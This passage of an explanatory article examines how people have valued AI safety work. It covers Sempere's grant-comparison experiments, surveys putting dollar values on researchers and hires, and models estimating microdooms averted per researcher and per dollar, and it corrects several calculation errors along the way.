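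This is far more often than chance would explain. If the two methods' errors were independent, and each interval described its own method's error correctly, the intervals would fail to overlap between 2% and 10% of the time, depending on how similar their widths were, or in at most four or five cases out of 45. For equally wide intervals to fail to overlap 42% of the time, each would have to be about a third of the proper width on a logarithmic scale, so that someone who said "10 to 100" should have said something like 1 to 1,000. This calculation is rough, but it supports Sempere's impression that the ranges were too narrow. He thought some participants might have been giving expected values, which would justify narrower ranges but would not explain why two estimates of the same expected value failed to overlap.

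Part of the trouble came from how the app combined the answers. For one participant's estimate of the scholarships, it combined 5,243 chains of comparisons, which took an hour and a half. The result had a 90% interval from about 8 to 330,000 on that participant's scale, but a small share of extremely high values pulled the mean up to about 1.5 million, more than four times the top of the interval. A participant wrote afterwards that the combined estimates were very surprising, and that they had little feel for how several lognormal distributions compare after a program aggregates them.

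For answers given as ranges, Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022) proposes a weighted version of his least-squares method, in which more precise answers count for more. With the usual weights, one participant's answer of "5 to 10" would count 44 times as much as the same participant's "0.1 to 10". This method would avoid the problem of thousands of chains, but it gives more weight to narrow ranges, many of which seem to have been overconfident in this experiment.

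### How far the group agreed after discussion

The final estimates were much closer together. Four people, each using their own scale of about 100 points, gave the Oxford grant intervals that began at 20 or more: 20 to 180, 23 to 233, 41 to 124 and 48 to 90. The other two intervals were −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere pointed out that all six overlap.

Overlap is a weak test of agreement, however. The six intervals share only the values between 48 and 54, and the widest, 0.1 to 1,000, would overlap with nearly any estimate. The medians are more informative. If the four intervals that start at 20 or more are lognormal, their medians lie between 60 and 73, so four people agreed that this one grant held most of the value. The widest interval has a median of only 10, and the participant who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm.

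The group also agreed that several grants were close to worthless. Most participants gave most of the total value to one grant, although they spread the value a little more evenly than the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the items hold four-fifths of the value. They still disagreed about how negative a grant's value could be.

Some of the published figures contain errors. A reader noticed that the combined range for the fellowship went down to −73, although no individual's range went below −2.4. One participant's range for the fellowship was 250 to 320, which is too high for the scale and does not include that participant's own median of 35.

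### Shared information or social pressure

Sempere gave two explanations for the agreement. The participants may have learned from each other, as Leech had hoped when he recommended discussion after the first experiment, or they may have yielded to social pressure and groupthink. Sempere added that deference would improve the estimates if the group correctly identified who knew most about each grant.

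He concluded that convergence was "a weak and positive signal of accuracy", and cited Aumann's agreement theorem. Under this theorem, two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing, so persistent disagreement is a sign that something has gone wrong. But people can stop disagreeing without good reason, so the theorem doesn't show that a group that agrees has reasoned well.

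Several features of the experiment would have pushed the answers together even if nobody had learned anything. One was that everyone received the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's opinions of the grants. Some participants said they paid these little attention, while others found them useful. Sempere was not very worried, and compared the briefing to a base rate that a forecaster might reasonably anchor on. Eli Lifland, who commented on a draft, disagreed. He would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and he was not reassured by Sempere's belief that the anchor was accurate, since the opinions were Sempere's own.

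The last stage also made it hard to give extreme answers. In the app, one participant's mean for the scholarships was 34 million times the mean for the Stanford grant. Someone who divides 100 points among nine grants and gives each at least a tenth of a point cannot express a ratio above 1,000. Some of the shift from early disagreement to late agreement may therefore come from the change of format. One participant believed that the group had converged through common sense, by moving points between grants, and that the pairwise comparisons had contributed little.

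It is also hard to say how much the hour of discussion changed. Sempere compared one person's answers from two methods before the discussion with different people's answers after it, and he had no intervals for the first best guesses to show how much the participants already agreed. Participants also accidentally gave means in the first round and medians in the second. For a range as wide as the 0.1 to 1,000 that one participant gave the Oxford grant, the mean is about fifty times the median, so this mix-up alone could make an unchanged opinion appear to move by that much. The month's delay, which Sempere blamed partly on his own procrastination over the confusing first results, gave people time to forget their reasoning or change their minds for unrelated reasons.

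One participant missed the discussion and only read the notes. If Sempere listed the intervals in the order he numbered the participants, this person answered 48 to 90 for the Oxford grant, close to the majority. Reading notes alone involves less social pressure than being in the room, so this slightly favours the view that the participants agreed because of shared information rather than social pressure. But this is only one case, and notes can anchor a reader just as a briefing can.

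Sempere proposed, but did not run, a better test in which a separate group, or one person with good judgment, would value the grants independently and compare the results. In the *TASTE* study, which was similar, discussion in pairs did not raise agreement with outsiders overall. Its participants scored proposals for future work, whereas Sempere's evaluated finished grants, about which there are more facts to share. Still, the study's result gives no general reason to think that agreement after discussion means greater accuracy.

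### What the exercise cost

Sempere estimated that the experiment took 20 to 40 hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, and that nearly half of this was his own time, mostly spent writing up the results. At $100 an hour, each valuation would cost less than half a percent of even the smallest grants, which were $100,000 each. He thought practice might reduce the time to about one hour per grant.

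He also thought the time would grow only in proportion to the number of grants, because an organiser could sort them into groups, have people compare grants within each group, and then compare the best from each. He guessed that funders connected with effective altruism made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, so valuing them all would take half to two full-time workers. In practice, the work would be spread over many people, who would lose time switching to it from their own jobs. His count included the FTX Future Fund, which closed two months later when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

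Quick estimates are useful only if they contain information, and Lifland preferred to study whole organisations and research agendas in depth rather than extend shallow estimates to every grant. One participant also wanted more evidence. To evaluate a programme that funds ten people, an evaluator ideally needs a table of everything they produced, with comments from others in the field, but the participants had only a short briefing and at most half an hour to read it. The same participant thought the results were clearly mediocre, but expected that of a first attempt and wanted to build on it.

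### The direct estimate for GovAI

To show what the alternative would look like, Sempere estimated in basis points how much the Oxford group, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had reduced existential risk. GovAI had published an account of how it expected its research to reduce the danger, which Sempere simplified into a chain of steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might arrive before 2030. It might be built in Britain, and if so probably by DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory. GovAI might then have raised the chance that things would go well, which he put at 50% without its help.

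He gave each step a single number, then replaced the numbers with ranges. The last column of this table gives the mean of each range, assuming that it is lognormal:

| Step | Single number | Range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.4% |
| Built in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25.2% |
| Built by DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89.7% |
| Rise in the chance of a good outcome | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.7 points |

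Sempere reported that the single numbers give a risk reduction of 0.081%, or 8.1 basis points. They actually give twice as much:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162 = 0.162%

He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%. But he wrote that GovAI raised the chance to 55%, and that 5-point rise already takes the starting value into account. Multiplying by 50% would be right if GovAI had raised the chance by a twentieth of its starting value, to 52.5%.

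The error in the second calculation is larger. When factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so the last column gives

0.094 × 0.252 × 0.897 × 0.027 ≈ 0.00056, or about 0.056%

Sempere's code cuts off any probability above 100%, which lowers the result to 0.052%. He reported 0.52%, apparently because he misplaced the decimal point by one place. A few lines later he used 0.72%, which his inputs don't produce either.

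Sempere concluded that using ranges made the estimate about six times higher. With these errors corrected, using ranges instead reduces it to about a third, mainly because he had become less optimistic about the last step. He wrote that nobody should be surprised if such estimates vary by an order of magnitude, but a reader who expects that much variation is unlikely to notice a tenfold error. The corrected estimate also has a wide spread. Its median is only 0.011%, well below the mean, and its 90% interval runs from about 0.0006% to 0.2%, or from 6 to 2,000 microdooms.

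Sempere's practical conclusion still holds after the correction if his other inputs are kept. He multiplied 0.72% by a price per basis point that another researcher had suggested, and found that funders should be willing to pay $7.2 billion to $72 billion for GovAI's work. The corrected 0.052% gives about $0.5 billion to $5 billion, still far more than GovAI's budget. But all of these sums depend on the last step, and his main evidence for it was that Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He admitted that a better estimate of the rise could be anywhere from under 0.5 points to over 5.

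Lifland thought the estimate too optimistic. He also objected that it left out the way he expected GovAI to matter most, which was drawing people into the field. Sempere answered that a crude estimate based on Dafoe's position still meant something. Including field-building would raise the total, so its omission is no reason to expect a lower figure, but it does mean that the model counts only one route to impact. The model also covers all of GovAI's work, whereas the participants valued a single grant of $429,770. Sempere noted that GovAI came out as outstanding under both methods, but because they valued different things, neither result does much to confirm the other.

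The example does support his main argument for explicit models, which is that other people can check them. A reader can find both mistakes in a few minutes, replace the 5 points with 0.5 and see the answer fall to a tenth. There is no similar way to check the 71 points that a participant gave the same grant.

### Sempere's change of mind

Before the experiment, Sempere suspected that estimating a quantity such as basis points of risk reduction would take too much effort to be practical. Afterwards, he was more convinced that people can do it meaningfully with some effort. He recommended modelling a project's pathway to impact for important decisions, and using relative estimates for lower-level decisions where nobody has time to build a model. He also thought relative estimates were useful for finding disagreements.

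Gooen did not give up relative values altogether, because evaluators can publish results as ratios without collecting judgments that way. They can build a careful model of each project and then compare the results. He pointed out that if people later decide that the future is larger than they thought, or switch from counting years of healthy life to counting fractions of the future, their absolute figures change, but the ratios between similar projects may stay about the same.

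Modelling every grant is difficult mainly because few recipients explain how their work is supposed to help as clearly as GovAI did, and writing such an explanation could take too long for a small grant. Sempere hoped that evaluators could write templates and reuse them.

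## Surveys that ask practitioners to trade one good for another

Sempere's grants experiment depended on six people who knew something about nine grants. A survey requires much less of each person, so it can reach more people, and it can include things that aren't research, such as a new journalist or a better government policy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran a survey of readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, and published it around 2024 as *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*.

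### A researcher as the unit

Alexander received 61 responses and kept 50. He excluded the other 11, mostly because the respondents had failed an opening question that checked whether they understood the task.

His unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which places junior researchers with experienced mentors. He didn't use dollars because respondents managed very different amounts of money, so a dollar would not mean the same to all of them. He specified a typical graduate rather than the last one admitted. A respondent who thought creating one new AI journalist was as good as creating two such researchers would answer 2.

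One of the goods was $1 million going to a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. A respondent who valued that million the same as N researchers was valuing each researcher at $1,000,000 / N. The median value was $125,000 per researcher, or eight researchers per $1 million. The median suits this conversion because, like the geometric mean and unlike the ordinary average, it gives equivalent results whether the ratio is dollars per researcher or researchers per dollar.

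Alexander rounded the price to $100,000. He warned that the median came from a wide range of estimates and recommended the results only as a very rough starting point. The results changed little when he split respondents by policy or technical background, or when he weighted them by experience or by how much he trusted them.

Commenters compared the medians with each other, and their ratios are enough to reconstruct the main exchange rates:

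| Good | Value in typical technical researchers | Value at $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One typical AI policy person | 0.7 | $88,000 |
| One AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| One good maker of explanatory videos | 2 | $250,000 |
| One technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| One extraordinary AI policy person | 15 | $1.9 million |
| A 5-point improvement in a big AI company's approach to safety | 20 | $2.5 million |
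| A 5-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 | $8.1 million |

By these figures, it would take 93 typical policy people, or between four and five extraordinary ones, to improve US policy by five points. One extraordinary technical researcher came out as worth one and two-thirds times as much as a new organisation. The commenter who made most of these comparisons thought a couple of them sounded very wrong but wouldn't say which.

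Some of the strangeness may come from dividing one median by another, which can produce a rate that few respondents hold. Suppose three people value a journalist at 2, 5 and 20 researchers, and a policy worker at 4, 10 and 1, respectively. The medians are 5 and 4, so a journalist seems to be worth 1.25 policy workers. But the first two people think a policy worker is worth twice as much as a journalist.

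### What commenters disputed

One commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought the results were far too pessimistic about public policy. The United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies, and it has a $6 trillion budget and the world's most powerful military. The commenter could not believe that a 5% improvement in its AI policy was worth no more than $8.1 million given to a good grantmaker, or 13 technical academics. Another participant mostly agreed, but pointed out that the best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed to be influential. If so, $8 million might buy an improvement of that size. A third asked how these think tanks were influential, and nobody in the thread gave evidence either way.

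Part of the dispute was about what "5 points" meant. In Alexander's form, quoted in the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, respondents were to imagine the whole range of possible US AI policies, ranked by their own idea of a good outcome. The option would move the centre of that range from the 50th percentile to the 55th and leave the variance unchanged. One person had read it as 5% of the US government's current competence on the gravest AI risks, and complained that this would be easy to achieve because that competence was close to zero. They accepted that the form's definition was better, but saw little difference between outcomes so close to the middle and would probably still have chosen the 32.5 video makers, who were worth the same on the medians.

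Even with the clearer definition, each respondent has to supply the most important number, which is how much the value of US policy typically varies. On a bell curve, the 55th percentile is about an eighth of a standard deviation above the 50th, so the option is worth about an eighth of that number. Two people who agree about everything that think tanks do could give answers ten times apart if one believes that the value of policy varies ten times as much.

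The descriptions of people were loose too. A commenter noted that even very sharp technical researchers differ in impact by four orders of magnitude or more, so the "extraordinary" researcher could be almost anyone in that range. The commenter also thought one of the list's two policy people was badly underqualified compared with a typical technical researcher and the other badly overqualified. Others asked whether "academic" included doctoral students, and whether an item with no stated duration meant a whole career. If some respondents valued a year of work and others a career, the spread in their answers would overstate how much they disagreed about value.

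In a longer argument about MATS itself, a commenter who evidently worked there reported that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. Another replied that this didn't show MATS should get more money, because the last person admitted is worse than the typical one, and most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours on reading and community programmes that somebody else paid for. The first commenter conceded that if applicants could be ranked in a single line, the last one admitted might be worth less than 80% of the typical one, and the multiple would fall to three or four. But the commenter added that MATS mentors choose by their own criteria and rarely compete for the same people, and that the sixth cohort was both larger and, according to mentors, more skilled than any before it. This answers the point about declining quality fairly well,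 but not the one about earlier costs, which a funder would have to include before comparing the survey's price with the programme's.

One commenter tested whether the answers formed a coherent pattern, leaving out two questions that Alexander had added partway through and many early respondents had not answered. The remaining items fell into three groups, covering policy and think tanks, outreach, and technical work. Several ways of analysing the data gave broadly the same groups. This reassured the commenter that the answers meant something, though not that they were right.

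A poor opinion of MATS graduates would raise a respondent's value for every other good at once, which could not by itself create the three groups. People seem to have answered from real views about which kinds of work matter. But the survey has no loops of comparisons like those that exposed contradictions in Sempere's experiments, because each good is valued only once, always in the same unit. It would not detect a respondent who would reverse an answer if asked to compare two of the goods directly.

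### What leaders would give up to keep a hire

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to make similar trades in dollars. Most of these organisations do not work only on AI, but the respondents included staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. It ran a small survey in 2016 and reported a larger one in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). Leaders stated how much money would make up for a typical recent hire having been unavailable to them or anyone else for three more years. The median was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. One outlier raised the mean for senior hires from $3.6 million to $7.6 million.

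A year later, in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the medians had risen to $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one. Nine of the 27 people who answered would have given up $10 million or more to keep a senior hire. The middle 80% of answers ran from $380,000 to $20 million for senior hires and from $60,000 to $3.2 million for junior ones, about a fifty-fold range in each case.

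Forum readers wondered why organisations that valued staff so highly turned away good applicants. In October 2018, 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* that the leaders had been valuing people they had already found, trained and learned to trust, while a new recruit would take up senior staff time and might not work out. The question's writer had asked about past hires because they expected leaders to judge them more reliably than future ones, but now thought this was probably a mistake.

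The following year, in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours thought mistakes had probably inflated the figures and advised people not to rely on them when choosing careers. Most leaders had probably answered from gut feeling within a couple of minutes. It also offered other explanations, two of which matter when interpreting any survey of this kind.

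Small differences in candidates' output can become large differences in net value. In the article's invented example, each hire uses $100,000 of a manager's time. A hire who produces $150,000 of value therefore has a net value of $50,000, and one who produces $110,000 has a net value of $10,000, so a 36% difference in output becomes a fivefold difference in net value.

The other explanation for a high figure may be that extra dollars are worth little to the organisation. If it can raise funds whenever it wants, its leader would demand a huge sum in exchange for even an ordinary employee. Alexander's dollar figure is less exposed to this problem because his million went to a grantmaker who could spend it anywhere. 80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question with a similar fix, in which a genie offers either an applicant who beats the next best by as much as the last hire seemed to, or a sum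 of money for whichever organisations the respondent names.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, run with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, split the old question into three. The respondents came from 25 attendees at a meeting of people who run effective altruism's community-building organisations. The table gives mean answers, with the 2018 means for comparison:

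| Year | What the money would make up for | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Losing a recent hire to all work for three years | $1,050,000 | $7,400,000 |
| 2024 | Hiring the second-choice applicant instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024 | A person of the same lifetime potential not joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

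For junior hires, the last figure is 23 times the first one from 2024. Each figure suits a different decision. An applicant deciding whether to take a job should look at the gap between first and second choice, because somebody else would otherwise fill the post. A recruitment programme that brings in people who would never have joined should look at the last row. Rethink Priorities calculated that one such junior recruit a year would seem to justify a $2 million budget.

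Answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two said afterwards that they had felt rushed. One wanted the organisers to ask about the same trade in several ways and check that the answers agreed. David Moss, who wrote the report with Willem Sleegers, thought this would lengthen a survey that people already found too long. He also noted that, for years, differently worded questions had produced very high figures. If those figures were misleading, he suspected social desirability more than confusion, because leaders may feel they ought to put a high value on colleagues.

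### How much weight a median can bear

The median of such answers is a good guide to opinion in the group that replied, because extreme answers and some kinds of error have little effect on it. In 2017, for example, many people gave 1/x instead of x on one of the trickier questions. A few such mistakes hardly move a median but can badly distort a mean.

A survey's median is less precise than a single figure suggests. If answers are roughly lognormal and spread as widely as those on senior hires in 2018, the median of 27 answers could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction because of who happened to reply. With 50 answers and the same spread, the factor is about 1.7, so Alexander's $125,000 would be compatible with anything from about $70,000 to $210,000. This makes the tripling of the senior median between 2017 and 2018 look less like a change of mind, particularly as the mean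 did not rise. Respondents may also have remembered the previous year's published results.

A larger sample would reduce that error but not a bias that all respondents share, such as the one Moss suspected. A median also ignores how far above it the high answers are. If the third of leaders who named $10 million or more had named $100 million, the median would still be $3 million. Rethink Priorities preferred the mean because it better captures the total value of hires.

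Changing the question can matter more than any of this. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, twenty times Alexander's price for a researcher. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other. A person whom one of those three would hire is rarer than a typical MATS graduate, and the 2018 respondents may have thought that Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do little good elsewhere. But a funder would set very different budgets depending on which figure they took as "the value of an alignment researcher".

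More recent surveys of AI safety organisations have concentrated on which people are scarce. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reported that organisations struggled to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. His summary gives no dollar values. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, and found that the field was short of senior researchers who could supervise them. It also counted only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, too few for the field's needs. These shortages reduce the value of both of Alexander's reference points, the newly trained researcher and the million dollars in good hands, because someone has to supervise the researcher and decide where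 the money goes.

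## Models of risk reduced per researcher and per dollar

Most models of alignment work estimate how much one more researcher or dollar reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe. The modeller has to explain this effect as a set of numbers, which other people can dispute one at a time. Survey respondents can put a dollar value on a researcher without explaining how that researcher reduces risk.

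### From a few guesses to a marginal estimate

The simplest method needs three guesses: the total existential risk from advanced AI, allowing for the safety work that people will do anyway; the share of that risk that a safety community twice as large would remove; and the size of the community when dangerous systems arrive. Then

risk averted by one person ≈ total risk × share removed by a doubling ÷ size of the community

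Suppose the risk is 10%, the community has 1,000 members, and doubling the community would remove a tenth of the risk. One person then averts 0.1 × 0.1 / 1,000, or 10 microdooms.

An early online calculator worked this way, and its builders expected its answers to be right to within a few orders of magnitude. They suggested that anyone whose estimate falls far below one in 10 billion should probably do something else, since fewer than 10 billion people are alive and that is about an equal share of humanity's influence over its future. This benchmark is very low. The estimate in the example above is 100,000 times higher, and someone choosing between good careers also needs estimates for the alternatives.

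One early user complained that the method replaced a question he couldn't answer with two others he couldn't answer, although he later agreed that it helped. Another thought that early work is worth more per person than late work. The method's builders agreed but guessed that this changed the result by less than a factor of ten.

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) found only one earlier attempt to value a whole career, published by Jordan Taylor in 2022. Taylor assumed a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert disaster in the scenarios where their work mattered, and divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average value of a researcher, while somebody choosing a career needs the marginal value. The first 500 people probably achieve much more than half of what 1,000 would.

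The commenter proposed that each doubling of cumulative research effort should remove a fixed percentage of the remaining risk, and mentioned 5% to 10% as an example. If *d* is that percentage, *r* the current risk and *E* the effort so far, one more unit of effort lowers the risk by

*r* × (−ln(1 − *d*) / ln 2) ÷ *E*

The middle term is 0.074 when *d* is 5% and 0.152 when *d* is 10%. Taylor responded by adding a correction to the spreadsheet, based on how much the chance of success would fall if the community were half its size.

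Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down how talent turns into results. A brilliant researcher might be unable to solve alignment alone but succeed with an organisation around them, in which case returns would rise before they fell. The doubling rule excludes rising returns. If each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, a field that grew a hundredfold would still leave 71% of the risk in place, and at 10% it would leave half. People who think the right hundred hires could solve the problem will reject the rule, and there is no data that would change their minds.

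### The microdoom models

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a 2023 forum post, uses three models to estimate what one person in the field achieves. The post calls these models extremely naive and assumes that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

The logarithmic model starts from an ideal workforce of *N* people who would together cut the risk by *A*. The reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so *n* people achieve

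*A* × ln *n* / ln *N*

and, taking the derivative, one more person adds about

*A* / (*n* × ln *N*)

The author put *A* at 20 percentage points, *n* at 350 and *N* at 100,000. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the formula gives 0.20 / (350 × 11.5), or just under 50 microdooms (the post reports 49).

Several results follow from the formula but do not appear in the post. The existing 350 people have removed 10.2 of the possible 20 percentage points of risk, an average of 291 microdooms each, which is nearly six times the marginal contribution. Each doubling of the workforce removes 1.2 percentage points. That is a 6% relative cut in a 20% risk, so the model roughly matches the rule that Taylor's commenter suggested.

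The result depends heavily on the current size of the field and very little on the ideal size. If the ideal workforce were 10 million, the estimate would fall only from 50 microdooms to 35. Hazem, using a count from September 2025, puts the field at about 1,100 people, of whom some 600 do technical work. With 1,100 people, the formula gives 16 microdooms. The technical side has been growing by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate for ten years, it would have 7,400 people, and the next one would avert 2.3 microdooms. When the estimate was made, a reader warned that newcomers should expect a much larger field because AI risk was gaining mainstream support, though he thought the collapse of FTX might reduce funding.

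The linear model assumes that growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and that every recruit contributes equally. Each recruit is therefore worth 0.10 / 9,650, or about 10 microdooms, however many people have already joined. In the logarithmic model, the same expansion cuts the risk by only 5.8 points, but the earliest recruits account for far more of the reduction. The next recruit is worth the same in both models when the field has about 1,700 people.

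The Pareto model describes how impact varies among people already in the field, using a heavy-tailed curve that economists often use for wealth. The author assumed that the 350 people have together cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for nine-tenths of this. The post gives a mean of 286 microdooms per person, which is 10 percentage points divided by 350. Like Taylor's original figure, this is an average, and it would be the same for any other curve.

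The percentiles do depend on the curve. The median person averts 31 microdooms, the person at the 80th percentile 106, and the person at the 90th percentile 269, which is still below the mean. In a Pareto distribution,

value = minimum × (share of people who do better)^(−1/α)

and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Between the median and the 90th percentile, the share of people who do better falls by a factor of 5, from 50% to 10%, while the value rises by a factor of 8.7. So 1/α is ln 8.7 / ln 5, or 1.34, and α is about 0.74. Other pairs of percentiles from the post give nearly the same answer. A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only when α is above 1, so the published percentiles belong to a distribution that has none. If the field kept recruiting from this curve, its average would go on rising without limit as it found ever rarer stars.

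A tenth of the people can do nine-tenths of the good under a Pareto distribution with a finite mean, such as one with an α of 1.05. If the mean is 286 microdooms, this distribution has a median of 25 and a 90th percentile of 118, less than half the published figure.

The published numbers are consistent for a fixed group of exactly 350 people. Ranking them along the curve reproduces the 10-point total to within about 1%, but the top person accounts for almost a third of it and the top five for about 60%. A newcomer's expected contribution therefore comes almost entirely from the small chance of becoming one of those few. Taylor thought that people with no information about their own ability should use the mean. A commenter replied that most people do have some information, since someone with published research and a place on a top doctoral programme can reasonably expect to do better than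 someone with neither.

The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom under every model. This follows from its assumption that the risk can be reduced by 10 or 20 percentage points. With 1,100 people in the field, the logarithmic model gives one microdoom per additional person if 100,000 people could reduce the risk by only 1.3 points. In a forecasting tournament that Hazem cites, superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Even if 100,000 people could eliminate that risk, one more person today would avert 0.3 microdooms.

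### What a microdoom is worth, and what it should cost

Eight billion people are alive, so averting a microdoom saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so saving 8,000 lives through them would cost about $40 million. This comparison leaves out future generations and treats a death in a catastrophe as equivalent to the death of a young child, which is what the charities mostly prevent. A reader of the post mentioned a paper that used an older AI safety model and found a cost of $16 to $12,000 per present life saved. That is about $130,000 to $96 million per microdoom, a range that includes $40 million, so it doesn't settle whether AI safety beats global health on this measure.

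Linch Zhang, who took part in Sempere's first experiment, had asked the same question from the funder's side in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021). His own answer was that he would pay $100 million for work that reliably removed a basis point of risk, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against funding the work itself, but favoured funding research into it. These thresholds equal $1 million to $10 million per microdoom, 4 to 40 times lower than the $40 million above.

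The gap exists because the two figures measure different things. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, illustrated the difference with headphones. He valued a good pair at $6,000 or more for its effect on his mood and work, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500, so paying $6,000 would have been a mistake. Similarly, $40 million is what a microdoom is worth to someone who would otherwise give to global health, but a funder choosing between AI projects needs to know the lowest price at which anyone can supply one. Sempere wrote the piece several years before he published it, and suspected that confusing value with price had inflated the valuations of projects aimed at the long-term future.

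Zhang worked backwards to his price from the cost of one project, rather than deriving it from a model. He declined to name the project but said people had come to regard it as worth funding. He then adjusted for his possible bias in its favour and for his expectation that more money would arrive. A friend got slightly smaller figures by dividing the available funds by the remaining risk and discounting the result. In September 2022, Zhang added a warning that his numbers were off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and that he worried about other people basing large decisions on them.

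SoGive, which advises donors on charities, collected the answers to Zhang's question and a few others in *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism*. They clustered around a median of $1 billion (about £750 million) per basis point, which SoGive tentatively adopted as its standard. Some respondents had estimated very different things. One assumed that grants for the long-term future were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants and calculated the implied price, $34 million to $340 million, by a method he himself called wrong. Sempere valued all future lives at a discount and reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. SoGive recommended surveying funders and experts before relying on its standard for important decisions, and thought it more suitable for whole categories of work than for single projects.

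Open Philanthropy estimated a cost of $20 billion per basis point of risk reduced, based on research into faster responses to new pathogens. A reader of Zhang's question explained that Open Philanthropy meant this as a conservative lower bound on the good its last dollars could do, and that it considered AI work more cost-effective. Zhang calculated that the estimate comes to about $25,000 per present life saved, several times what malaria charities spend to save a life.

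Sempere tried to derive, from first principles, lower and upper limits on what funders should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point. The lower limit assumes that existential risk funders hold $3 billion to $15 billion, that total risk is 7% to 30%, and that spending all the money to eliminate the risk would be a good outcome. Dividing the money by the risk gives a mean of $5.4 million per basis point, and he thinks funders should eagerly accept anything that cheap. For the upper limit, he imagined humanity employing 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to reduce risk from 100% to zero. This gives about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive.

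An estimate for technical AI safety research falls between these limits. Sempere guessed that the whole community had removed between 0.01% and 2% of risk, with 300 to 10,000 people working for 3 to 7 years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. This gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million and a mean of $94 billion. The mean is so high because the model includes a small chance that the field achieved almost nothing, which would make the cost per basis point enormous. SoGive, which had commissioned the work, thought the community might have achieved more than Sempere allowed, with fewer people and in less time, but at a higher cost per person.

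| Figure | Per basis point | Per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, lower limit | $5.4 million | $54,000 |
| Sempere, technical safety research (median) | $27 million | $270,000 |
| Zhang, thresholds for funding | $100 million to $1 billion | $1 million to $10 million |
| SoGive, median of other people's answers | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Sempere, upper limit | $3 billion | $30 million |
| Present lives at $5,000 each | $4 billion | $40 million |
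| Open Philanthropy, conservative minimum | $20 billion | $200 million |

Respondents to Alexander's survey valued a typical new researcher at $125,000, which is less than these prices imply. If that researcher averts 16 microdooms, they are worth $16 million to $158 million at Zhang's price, at least 126 times as much. Either the respondents thought a new researcher achieves far less than the logarithmic model implies, or they thought a good grantmaker can buy a microdoom for far less than $1 million. At Sempere's lower limit, $125,000 buys 2.3 microdooms and the gap shrinks to a factor of seven. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that few people in the field act as if both the model and Zhang's price were correct.

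The more recent *Introducing Impact List* (2026) describes a website that ranks 73 philanthropists by the expected value of their donations. For AI risk, its central input is the cost of changing the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million, or one microdoom. According to a reader of the announcement, the default works out at $137 per life saved over the next hundred years. At 8,000 lives per microdoom, this is about $1.1 million, near the bottom of Zhang's range. But the site's creator obtained most of the estimates by having language models synthesise existing research, much of it from effective altruism, so the agreement may only come from using the same forum posts. The site also doesn't distinguish average from marginal effectiveness.

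Estimates also differ because people apply the basis point to different risks. Two people can agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next few decades and still credit it with very different numbers of microdooms, if one expects the danger to pass and the other expects it to last for centuries. If it lasts, humanity probably succumbs later anyway, so surviving this century preserves less. SoGive, following the philosopher David Thorstad, calculated that if the risk were the same in every century, it would have to fall from one in six to about 11 in 10,000 per century to raise the chance of surviving 800,000 years by one basis point. Most of the people who answered Zhang seem to have had only the current century in mind.

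### The 2026 career calculator

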